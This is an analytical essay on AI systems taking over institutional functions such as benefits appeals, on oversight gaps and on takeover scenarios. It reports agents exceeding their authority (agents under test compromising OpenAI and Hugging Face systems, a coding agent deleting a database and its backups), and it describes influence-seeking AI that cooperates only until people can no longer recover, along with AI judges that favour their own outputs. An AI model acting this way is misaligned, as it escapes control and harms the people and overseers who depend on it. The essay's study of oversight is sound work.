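# Could AI come to run critical institutions faster than people can oversee the handover?

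## What it means for an AI system to run an institutional function

Banks, electricity companies and government offices do much of their work through routine decisions, such as whether to release a payment, how much power to draw from each plant, or whether an applicant qualifies for unemployment benefits. For a long time, staff made these decisions or wrote the fixed rules that ordinary software applied. AI systems can now make many of these decisions. Researchers and officials disagree about how quickly institutions will hand them over to AI and whether people will still be able to supervise the work afterwards.

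Nevada's unemployment appeals are a small example. When someone appeals against a decision on benefits, a state employee acting as a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. In 2024 the state planned to bring in a Google AI system that, as Fortune (2024) described it, would summarise hearing transcripts and documents and recommend a decision. When the tool was close to launch, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that it would go through the whole file, check the relevant Nevada law and issue a ruling, which the referee would then have to sign. Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and human review would add another 10 to 30; without AI the same work takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The change in wording may overstate the change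 in the tool, since a person has the last word in both accounts. But signing a finished ruling is different from weighing a recommendation, and state senator Skip Daly expects the habit to grow: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

Suppose Daly is right, and the referees agree with nearly every draft. The office might then start issuing rulings unless a referee objects within two days, and a year later have referees review only a sample. Nevada has announced neither step. Benefits would still arrive, the referees would keep their titles, and nobody would have declared that a machine now decides appeals. At some point in this process the AI system would have begun to run the function, and we need a few definitions to say when.

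### Functions, control and handover

A *critical function* is work whose failure would quickly harm many people, such as balancing a power grid, settling payments or paying benefits. The European Union uses a similar term, "critical infrastructure", which *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains as the assets and systems that vital services depend on. The paper counts eleven sectors under EU law, including banking and public administration. Sectors are too broad a unit for the present question, because a bank's advertising department belongs to a critical sector but could fail for a month without hurting anyone. Paying benefits is clearly a critical function. Michigan's unemployment agency, using an automated system called MiDAS, charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation in the system's first two years (Daily Press, 2026). The state's auditor general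 later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% involved no fraud.

*Operational control* is the power to decide and carry out the routine actions that keep a function running. It is narrower than the power to make policy. For example, legislators set the rules for who qualifies for unemployment benefits, and referees and clerks apply those rules to individual cases. A state could give the clerks' work to AI systems while legislators kept setting the rules. Sharma and Pursiainen call this arrangement "human-in-command", in which people set the goals and safety limits and AI works within them.

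A *handover* is the transfer of operational control of a function from people to AI systems, in one step or many. A board may vote for it, or it may happen unplanned as people adopt a series of small conveniences. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that delegating a task also means assigning authority, responsibility and accountability for it. In an unplanned handover, these can end up in different places. For example, a referee can still be blamed for signing a decision that the software has gradually gained the power to make.

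An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and acts on other systems. A program that requests the employer's records, applies the law, sends the ruling and starts the payment is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a referee's questions about benefit rules is not. An institution can hand over a function without an agent, as Michigan did, but agents widen the range of work it can hand over because they can take a case from beginning to end.

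### Degrees of delegation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation for the remote operation of undersea equipment, to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that this was not the original paper's purpose. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from the scale through the levels of driving automation to current schemes for AI agents. PetroWiki, a reference work for petroleum engineers, prints a revised version with eight levels, though six are enough for an appeals office.

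| Degree | What happens to an appeal | If the referee does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI informs | The system summarises the hearing and flags statements that conflict | No ruling goes out |
| AI recommends | The system proposes an outcome; the referee decides and writes the ruling | No ruling goes out |
| AI acts after approval | The system writes the ruling and sends it once the referee signs | No ruling goes out |
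| AI acts unless vetoed | The system sends the ruling after two days unless the referee stops it | The ruling takes effect |
| AI acts and reports | The system sends the ruling and lists it in a daily log | The ruling has already taken effect |
| AI acts alone | The system sends the ruling and reports to nobody | The ruling has already taken effect, and staff may never hear of it |

Requiring a person's approval and giving them a veto have different effects when that person does nothing. If a referee is on sick leave, rulings that need the referee's signature stall, while those that take effect unless the referee objects go through. Sharma and Pursiainen treat this distinction as the crucial one in their scheme, using "human-in-the-loop" for systems that cannot proceed without approval and "human-on-the-loop" for systems that run under a supervisor who may interrupt.

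American benefits agencies already use AI at several of these degrees. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI that informs staff by flagging possible problems in food-aid cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. In Colorado, Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool, described in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), that suggests topics to pursue with a claimant or employer and drafts questions that staff can edit or discard. Staff rated it highly, but in a randomised trial on historical cases, those who used it worked neither better nor faster than colleagues without it. Kansas has gone further, with machines handling what PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) calls "auto-adjudication" while workers concentrate on the cases that need human judgment. The simple claims there would fall somewhere in the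 last rows of the table, depending on how closely staff check the results.

A system's ability does not determine its place in the table. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, defining it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before each step or let a crude one run unattended. So an office moves down the table when somebody changes a setting, a rule or a habit. Better models give people a reason to make that change, and the dispute is largely about how hard that reason will be to resist.

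The amount of work an AI system does also doesn't determine whether it runs a function, since it could do nine-tenths of the work on a case and have no power over the outcome. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a paper on what people want from AI agents, separates execution, meaning how much of a task the AI performs, from authority, meaning whether consequential actions still need a person's approval or remain open to review or override.

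### Formal and effective control

*Formal control* is control that a person holds on paper, by title, signature or legal duty. *Effective control* is the practical ability to notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a similar distinction in 1997 between formal and real authority inside organisations. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to AI, arguing that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain it while managers keep the right to sign. Nevada's referees have some protection against this because they hold the hearings and hear the witnesses themselves. An official who reviews strangers' cases on paper knows only what is in the file, or in the AI summary if that is all the official reads.

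Several works try to define when a human approval is real. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), the person who approves must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation. Otherwise, the checkpoint risks becoming "ceremonial", and the person may be blamed for outcomes they cannot control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the person needs competence and time. Under *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a doctor who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must also be able to make a correction that takes effect. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a referee may spot and understand a mistake, but the correction may reach the payment system only after the claimant's rent is due. Time seems the easiest condition to lose. Michele Evermore, a former US Labor Department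 official, told Gizmodo that she was concerned about reviewers who are under pressure to clear a backlog and need only tick a box when they receive a machine's recommendation.

The table of degrees does not measure effective control. An office that lets its system send rulings, checks a well-chosen tenth of them the same day and can reverse the bad ones may control its outcomes better than an office whose referees sign every ruling unread. Control also depends heavily on whether an action can be undone, so Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on executing a financial trade than on drafting an email. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that needs only one easy approval to earn money poses much the same risks as an agent that needs none.

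### Hard cases

By the table, a household thermostat acts alone, because nobody approves its decision to start the boiler or reads a report afterward. Using one is still not a handover under the definitions, since heating one house is not a critical function, the owner chose the rule, and a cold room soon reveals a fault. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly the range of things a system can do, and a thermostat has a lot of autonomy but almost no agency. A similarly narrow controller in a power grid, however, does hold operational control over part of a critical function. Sharma and Pursiainen assign the balancing of loads within milliseconds to full automation, because people are physically too slow to do it. Engineers keep effective control through the limits and safeguards they build beforehand, and if those are good, the handover need not cause alarm.

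An aircraft autopilot holds an altitude and follows a route that the crew has entered, while the crew watches and can disconnect it. This is a partial and temporary handover, in which operational control passes to the autopilot for long stretches and then returns to the crew. The crew keeps effective control only if they are paying attention and can still fly the aircraft by hand. A benefits office that no longer trained referees would lose the equivalent of that manual skill, and might not find out until it needed it.

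Suppose a lender's loan officers receive an AI-generated credit score and have full authority to depart from it, but never do. Formally, the AI only recommends. The perfect rate of agreement does not prove that the score makes the decisions, because officers who examine each file and find the score sound would leave the same record as officers who copy it. The two groups would act differently only when the score is wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a test for AI companies that would work just as well in a bank, which is to plant flawed AI proposals and count how many the responsible people override. If the loan officers follow the flawed scores, the score is making the decisions. Managers who choose the cut-off may still have effective control over lending as a whole, provided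 that they check how the loans turn out.

The last case is an official who signs 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves a little under a minute for each. At Nevada's estimate of 10 to 30 minutes per review, the same work would take about 10 to 31 people. Some reviews may be even shorter. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent about lawsuits against American health insurers puts the average human review at 1.2 seconds per denied claim. The official has complete formal control but lacks effective control over most of the 500 cases. The number of cases alone doesn't prove this, though, because some unemployment claims, such as those for a layoff that the employer does not dispute, need little or no fact-finding, as Magesh and colleagues note. If 450 of the 500 were of that kind, the official could sign them after a glance and spend most of the day on the other 50. Effective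 control would then depend on how well the cases are sorted, and if an AI system also does the sorting, the official has effective control only over the cases that the system picks out.

### Handover and seizure

In a handover, an institution lets an AI system run one of its functions, whether by decision or by neglect. This differs from an AI system taking control that nobody gave it, by breaking into computers or acting beyond its permissions. It also differs from a small group using AI to seize a state, which is the subject of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Handovers could make such a seizure easier, since some of Forethought's scenarios depend on AI already at work in governments and armies. But a handover can also go badly when no AI system takes unauthorized control and nobody plots to seize power.

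### Two expectations

Some researchers expect a fast handover, in which rising AI ability and competition lead institutions to give up operational control before they can supervise its use. This would leave an *oversight gap*, the difference between the oversight a function needs and the oversight it gets. Pistillo and colleagues describe this process inside AI companies, which are handing AI agents the execution of research, its review and, to the least extent so far, decisions about it. The companies expect to complete the process between 2027 and 2028. It is a separate claim that banks and utilities will follow. In government, the pressure may come from a shortage of staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" for lack of resources.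 Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back, with minimal privileges and under continuous monitoring.

Others expect AI to take over operational control slowly, one task at a time, with *human checkpoints*, points at which an AI system cannot proceed until a person approves, remaining wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Even people who think AI is capable can hold this view, because they think institutions that answer to courts and regulators test a system before relying on it and keep someone responsible afterwards. The Century Foundation, a think tank, gave unemployment agencies advice that fits this view: start with simple, low-risk uses and keep testing after launch. Nevada's experience fits too, since the appeals tool was delayed because it was less accurate than the state wanted. At the meeting where Rojas spoke, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border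 Protection, took the opposite position from Rojas and argued for keeping people in the loop.

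## When oversight keeps pace and when it falls behind

Whether people can stay in the loop, as Phogat wanted, depends on what they have to keep up with. A supervisor may be too slow to stop one action before it does lasting damage. Or an institution may keep giving its AI systems new work while its review team stays the same size. People describe both failures as AI moving faster than humans can oversee, but a remedy for one can fail to fix the other.

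Oversight *keeps pace with an action* when someone can detect a problem, decide what to do and intervene before the harm becomes permanent. It *keeps pace with delegation* when an institution's supervisors, rules and tools grow as fast as the authority the institution gives to AI systems. A pension office might have weeks to correct any one decision but take on cases so quickly that nobody looks at most of them. A power company with three load-balancing controllers is in the opposite position. The controllers act too fast for any engineer to stop, but there are few enough of them to test thoroughly.

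### The time available to stop an action

For a single action, the condition is a comparison of times:

detection + decision + intervention < time until the harm is permanent

The time oversight takes is measured from when the AI system begins to act. Suppose an AI system rules on appeals, and each ruling goes out after two days unless a referee vetoes it. A referee who opens the file the next morning, spends an hour finding a mistake and takes a minute to block the ruling has kept pace. If the referee first opens the file on the third day, the ruling has already gone out, and correcting it depends on whether the office can still reverse it.

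If the ruling needs a signature instead, slow review causes delay rather than harm, provided that the person reviews the ruling before it takes effect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is not a meaningful control if that person arrives after the change that matters. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) defines people as having control if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome", and if they are accountable for failing to do so. When nobody can reverse a decision, they must be able to prevent or limit it beforehand.

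*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts understanding a problem between detecting it and deciding what to do about it, though the steps may overlap. Understanding can take far longer than the other steps. In May 2026, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test, but they didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. In the meantime, the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was not a handover, because nobody had given the agents that access, but a two-month delay in understanding would defeat the oversight of authorised work too.

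Engineers faced the problem of reaction time long before AI agents existed. In 1978, some reactor designs relied on operators to switch over the emergency cooling by hand after a pipe broke, and the time they had depended on the size of the break. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17* called for a time criterion for such actions and a decision on whether to automate them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action one time in ten. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a site can claim that the lower class of safety alarms cuts risk by a factor of ten at most. To claim more, it must meet the standard for a full safety system. These figures are for people answering an alarm about a process they know, so they are probably too optimistic for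 an official working through a pile of AI decisions. Experience may not make up for a lack of time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that, in research on people who supervise remote vehicles and other machines, the time available predicts how well they take over, often better than experience does.

AI agents can make that time very short. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, broadly defined to include chatbots. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 involved highly autonomous agents. In one case, a coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In other incidents, people had time to react but no working way to intervene. At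 an Australian telecommunications company, a bot kept sending technicians out in error while staff tried to stop it. The collection includes only reported failures, so it can't show how common such failures are.

If a competent person needs longer to review an action than the situation allows, people can't approve each action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that the institution must then either let the system act without case-by-case approval or not automate the task. Limits set beforehand, like those that engineers build into a power grid, make the first choice safer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that their users lack the information to step in before it is complete. Blycha and colleagues propose to write limits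 in advance, have software test every action against them, and send people only the cases that the limits leave unresolved. They have a commercial interest in this method. A limit can work before anyone understands what has gone wrong, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a sharp fall, but it doesn't protect against a danger that its author didn't think of.

### When harm becomes permanent

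The design of a process partly determines how long people have to correct a mistake before the harm is permanent. For example, an office that pays a claim in instalments has longer to catch an error than one that pays it all at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important test of how far to automate an action, because people can recover from an error that can be undone.

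*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for undoing an action completely: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, they must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup can restore a deleted file, but an email can't be undone once someone has read it. Wang and colleagues describe a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after a deceptive request. The export needed no approval, and it appeared in the firm's log only after the data had left. Restoring a backup can also erase changes that colleagues have made since it was taken.

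Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools that AI agents can use into five classes by how reversible their effects are. They put 115 in the least reversible class, which is 21.5% of the total but 57% of the 203 tools that can change anything. These labels are drafts and may overstate how reversible the tools are. When Sufi re-rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, about half of the new ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were less reversible.

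Researchers have paid little attention to undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents' memory and stored state, found that only 27 included a way to roll anything back. Even fewer included a way to undo effects outside the system, such as a payment.

### Oversight demand, capacity and achievement

An institution could meet the time condition for every action it examines and still fall behind because it examines too few. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for describing this problem. The paper is about AI companies that use AI to do their research, but its terms apply equally well to a bank or a benefits office.

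*Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including staff with the expertise to understand the work and the time and tools to exercise control. *Oversight achieved* is how much oversight takes place. The oversight gap is demand minus oversight achieved, rather than demand minus capacity, because some institutions have trained reviewers and good monitoring software but don't use them, out of negligence or to save money.

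People disagree about how much oversight the work needs, because oversight costs money and slows things down, and they differ on how much of either to accept. Chan and colleagues avoid this dispute by looking at whether demand for oversight is rising or falling. Two people who disagree about how much checking a benefits office should do could still agree that its oversight gap is widening.

AI can widen or narrow the gap between the oversight an institution needs and the oversight it can provide. The need grows when AI produces more decisions per hour, makes more mistakes than staff did, or takes on decisions with higher stakes. It shrinks if AI makes fewer mistakes. AI can add to the capacity for oversight by taking over routine work, which frees staff to review, and by leaving detailed logs. An employer can also monitor AI systems continuously, which employees would not tolerate. But managers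 may respond to the savings by cutting staff, and the people who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot an error. Even if nobody loses a job, the hours saved may go into producing more rather than into review.

Several works predict that oversight will fall behind because of its cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly lower the cost of automation, but verification still depends on scarce experts and on waiting to see how things turn out. In the model, organisations respond by deploying unverified work. This result depends on verification staying expensive, which cheap AI reviewers might change. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that oversight can cancel out much of an agent's benefit, since its main appeal is that it works alone. The decline in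 oversight may also be hard to see from outside. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for a state in which agents produce more than people can review and people approve the work by reflex. This can continue for a long time before a failure gets through.

An institution could adapt some of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose to check whether its oversight is keeping pace. A list of the actions its AI systems may take without approval indicates how much oversight it needs, and the hours that staff spend on review show part of how much it provides. The most direct evidence of a gap between the two is the proportion of AI outputs that turn out to be defective, broken down by how much review each received. Results from easy work may not carry over to harder work. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*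 (2026), most of them at well-resourced technology firms, gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to check afterwards.

### Two clocks

Institutions also have to keep up with changes in the AI systems themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish two numbers for every new generation of system. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope was fixed in advance. The review covers what the system can now do, where people should no longer trust it, and what remains unexplained.

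The length of a review doesn't determine its quality, so Rosenbacke and colleagues don't conclude that a company has lost control once checking takes longer than building. They are more concerned about *review debt*, which builds up when a company trains or releases its next system before it has properly assessed the problems it found in the last. They therefore want each company to publish a rule about what it must finish before taking the next step. A company could manipulate its own figures by starting to time the building late or by defining the review narrowly, so they eventually want an independent supervisor to time both. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and so have an interest in the proposal.

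A benefits office that buys its AI system instead of training it can fall behind in a similar way if updates arrive faster than it can test them. If the supplier changes the system every month and a full audit takes three months, each audit will describe a version the office no longer uses. With more audit teams, the office could examine every version, but each report would still arrive two months after the next version had come in. The office could also refuse each update until it had finished testing it, but it would then be running an older and perhaps less accurate system.

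### An invented example

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day on claims. Fifty reviewers each check 30 randomly chosen decisions a day, for a total of 1,500, or 15%. If the number of decisions doubles every year while the number of reviewers grows by 10%, the share they check falls each year to 1.1/2, or 55%, of what it was the year before.

| | Decisions a day | Reviewers | Decisions checked | Share checked | Rare errors that pass before the first catch (average) |
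|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10,000 | 50 | 1,500 | 15% | 12 |
| After one year | 20,000 | 55 | 1,650 | 8.3% | 23 |
| After two years | 40,000 | about 61 | 1,815 | 4.5% | 43 |
| After three years | 80,000 | about 67 | 1,997 | 2.5% | 79 |

To keep the share at 15%, the office would need 400 reviewers by the third year.

The last column concerns a rare and serious error, such as a false finding of fraud. Suppose that reviewers who see one recognise it half the time. Only experiments on reviewers could establish the rate for a real office. At 15% review, the chance that they catch any given error is p = 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, and the average number that pass before the first catch is (1 − p)/p, or about 12. After three years p has fallen to 0.0125 and the average has risen to about 79. There is about a one-in-twenty chance that the first 38 errors all get through now, and the same chance that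 the first 238 do so after three years. Better reviewers would help, but not enough. If they recognised nine errors in ten, the success rate that HSE says engineers assume for operators, an average of about 43 would still pass before the first catch after three years.

Measuring detection time in days gives a more reassuring but somewhat misleading picture. Suppose a fault causes an error in one decision in 10,000, so that the office makes one such error a day now and eight a day in the third year. Reviewers catch the first error after about 13 days now and about 10 days in the third year, because they check slightly more decisions in total. Although they find the fault sooner, it harms more than six times as many people before anyone notices it.

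Now suppose the AI system improves, so that its error rate halves every year. In the third year the office still makes only one such error a day while deciding eight times as many claims, which most people would call progress. But reviewers now take about 80 days to catch the first error. Someone who expects AI to take over gradually and safely could rightly point to the steady number of errors, and someone worried about a fast handover could rightly point to the 80 days.

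Common errors are much easier to find. If 2% of decisions contain a mistake that reviewers again recognise half the time, they find about 15 a day now and about 20 a day in the third year. For a mistake this frequent, the number of random checks matters far more than the share of decisions checked, and that number has gone up. Sampling therefore remains a good way to learn that a system has a common fault. It doesn't protect individual claimants, because in the third year about 1,600 decisions a day would contain the mistake and reviewers would find only about 20 of them. To protect claimants, the office would have to repair the system and reopen the old cases.

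### How limits, reversal and AI reviewers change the sums

Reviewers who check decisions at random waste effort on ones that could do little harm. Suppose that in the third year the office's software instead holds the 1% of decisions with the most money at stake until a reviewer approves them, and that 80% of the serious errors fall into this group. On average, only one or two serious errors would then get through before reviewers catch the first, instead of 79.

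The cases held by the limit take up 800 of the day's 1,997 checks, which leaves about 1,200 for the other 79,200 decisions. If a type of serious error never triggers the limit, about 131 such errors now pass before reviewers catch one, which is worse than under plain random sampling. The limit also helps only temporarily, because with the same growth the held cases alone would exceed the reviewers' capacity by the fifth year. Blycha and colleagues propose setting a maximum rate at which cases may go to people, and narrowing the AI system's authority or requiring a second approver when the flow exceeds it. Narrowing the authority ties delegation directly to capacity, though a manager with a backlog would be tempted to raise the maximum.

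Reversible decisions also help, by giving the office time to learn from the first error it catches. Suppose the office can fully reverse any decision for 30 days. With 80,000 decisions and eight serious errors a day, there is about a 95% chance that reviewers will catch at least one error before the oldest becomes permanent. The office can then search its records for similar cases and correct them all, so checking 2.5% of decisions protects far more than 2.5% of claimants. This works only if the office can recognise the similar cases and if repayment repairs the harm, and a refund does little for a claimant who has already lost their home.

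AI-assisted review could have the largest effect, for better or worse. Suppose a second AI system reads all 80,000 decisions and flags 1,600 for the human reviewers, who use their remaining checks on a random sample of the rest. If it flags 70% of the serious errors, fewer than two get through on average before the reviewers catch one. If it shares the first system's blind spot and flags none of them, about 394 get through, because the reviewers have spent most of their day on the wrong files. Shared blind spots are a real danger. Blycha and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and others in which a language model acting as a judge recognised its own outputs and scored them higher than other models' outputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore calls for measuring how independent an AI checker is from the system it checks. The office could do this roughly by planting errors, the test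 that Pistillo and colleagues proposed for people.

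## The argument for a fast handover, premise by premise

People who expect a fast handover think many real institutions will fall behind their AI systems, as the invented benefits office did. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

1. *Ability.* AI systems will soon do the work of some critical functions well and cheaply enough that institutions have good reason to give them operational control.
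2. *Adoption.* Many institutions will act on that reason within years rather than decades.
3. *Slow oversight.* In those same institutions, oversight will grow more slowly than the authority that AI systems hold.
4. *Lock-in.* An institution that has given up operational control will find it hard to take back.

If all four hold, AI systems will for a time run some critical functions without effective oversight.

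AI's ability matters to the argument because it gives institutions a motive to adopt AI. The argument doesn't strictly need this premise, since institutions can adopt systems that work badly, as Michigan did when it let MiDAS make fraud findings that were mostly wrong. Adoption and slow oversight together create the oversight gap, and lock-in determines how long it lasts. An office that could bring back its old staff within a week would be much less at risk. Critics therefore have the best case against the premises about adoption and slow oversight. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the one about adoption, which they expect to be slow wherever the stakes are high.

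If an institution starts with more oversight than it needs, slow growth in oversight takes time to open a gap. Suppose its reviewers could handle twice their present load. If the load doubles every year and their capacity grows by 10%, the spare capacity lasts about 14 months. For the argument to hold, oversight must also lag in the institutions that hand over control. If regulators let only well-supervised banks use AI agents for payments, oversight could fall behind across the economy without falling behind in payments.

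Legislation gives some support to the idea that oversight grows slowly. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that California passed SB 53, a fairly light law on transparency at AI companies, in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But a bank can hire reviewers or limit what its own software may do without waiting for a legislature.

The word "some" makes the conclusion easy to satisfy. Michigan arguably satisfied it years ago by handing one function to a system much cruder than today's AI. The real disagreement is about whether the same will happen in many critical functions within a few years.

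### From an oversight gap to a catastrophe

None of the four premises requires a hostile or deceptive AI system. Suppose a state legislature changes the rule on part-time earnings, and engineers overlook one group of claimants when they update a benefits office's software. The system keeps refusing that group, as its instructions require, and accurately records every refusal in a log that nobody reads. Thousands of people might go without money that the state owes them. This would be a grave failure, but it would be confined to one state, and a court or a newspaper would probably force a correction eventually.

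An argument that the handover would lead to catastrophe requires a further premise, that something would make failures spread or prevent people from correcting them. The cause could be an error that many institutions share, an attack, or AI aims that diverge from human ones.

Shared errors are dangerous because they remove the backup that institutions normally provide for one another. Suppose ten payment companies each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given month. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. When one company fails, its customers can turn to the others. If every fault comes from an AI model that all ten share, the chance that they fail together is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked at each company separately would see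 no difference. The risk for real companies would fall somewhere in between, because they would use different data and safeguards even with the same model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* adds that a shared failure can be hard to spot, since several AI agents that confidently make the same mistake look like several agents confirming a correct answer.

An attacker could exploit this uniformity by finding one deceptive input that works against every institution using the model. The damage would also depend on how much fallback capacity the institutions had kept. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. A handover to AI could weaken that resilience even if it did not cause the critical event.

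Aims can also diverge without deception, as when an AI system faithfully pursues a target that its owners chose badly. If it does so on a large enough scale, and people can no longer change the target, the result could be as bad as if the system had been hostile.

### Four accounts of how it could happen

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow and a sudden form of this divergence in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the slow form, institutions train AI systems on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it has prevented, so a system trained to lower the count might do it by suppressing complaints. People notice the early cases and correct them. As the systems grow more complex, the corrections become too hard for people to work out, so they give that job to AI as well.

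In the sudden form, training produces some systems that seek influence. Such a system would do good work while people could still replace it, because that would earn it more responsibility. Testing its behaviour would therefore reveal little. Once institutions depend on AI too heavily to recover from many failures at once, the system loses its reason to cooperate. Christiano expects this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when one failure can set off others. He also imagines a bloodless version, in which military leaders discover that their control is only formal when their machines ignore an order and their attempts to respond fail in the same way.

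Christiano relies on all four premises, but most heavily on lock-in, because the sudden failure begins only when people can't recover from it. To support the premise about adoption, he argues that countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. The catastrophe he describes depends on diverging aims, and he admits he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

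He gives no dates, but he says that his story assumes fairly broad use of AI, which becomes less likely the faster AI improves. If progress is very fast, he says, the same problems would arise inside an AI laboratory instead. This complicates the argument for a fast handover, because rapid progress makes the ability premise more plausible but gives banks and ministries less time to adopt one generation of AI before a far more powerful one exists.

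*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a handover driven mainly by companies adopting AI. In his main story, software companies sell a tool that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their jobs. Companies that automate make deals faster, and the rest fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities then begin trading mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web" that no longer needs outside suppliers.

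In one variant, banks automate to keep up with the transactions, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries must follow or decline. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Critch argues that competition leads to the same end whichever company or office takes each step, so restraining a single company changes little.

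Most companies in the web replace all their workers "within a few years". In a faster version, automated trading organisations have deals with almost every major company 150 days after the software's release. Critch takes no position on how fast this could really happen. Like Christiano, he uses all four premises and adds diverging aims, because the companies' software pursues production objectives that nobody fully understands.

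Competition gives companies a reason to automate, but it doesn't explain why automated companies would harm their owners. A company whose AI served its shareholders faithfully could trade just as fast as one whose AI didn't. The harm in Critch's story therefore depends on how well people can set and correct the aims of AI systems, and competition contributes only by leaving them less time to do so.

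Critch also tells a story about two countries that watch each other's weapons. In one version, each country's detection system retaliates automatically. In the other, the system reports to people who have orders to retaliate if it detects an attack. A malfunction leads to a catastrophic war in both versions, because the people know only what the system reports.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve ordinary people partly because people make them do so, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people's work. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, officials to run its offices, and police and soldiers who will follow orders. It therefore has reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably content, even where no election forces it to. Officials and soldiers can also refuse an order.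 Companies need workers too, and the wages they pay turn those workers into customers whose wishes other companies have to meet.

If AI systems do the work, these reasons weaken. The government can tax AI companies' profits instead of wages, and its software doesn't refuse orders out of conscience. People may keep their votes, but a government that no longer needs their labour or cooperation has less to lose by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it must prevail. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has stayed one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a change in where the government's money comes from.

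The same mechanism can work within a single office. A benefits agency that needs 50 referees has to listen when many of them call a new rule unworkable. After a handover, it no longer has to listen to them, and the claimants who remain have less influence over how it works, so the pressure that would otherwise close the oversight gap could weaken. Lock-in may also begin before the handover. If companies and students expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop paying for training in it, and fallback capacity shrinks while people are still doing the job.

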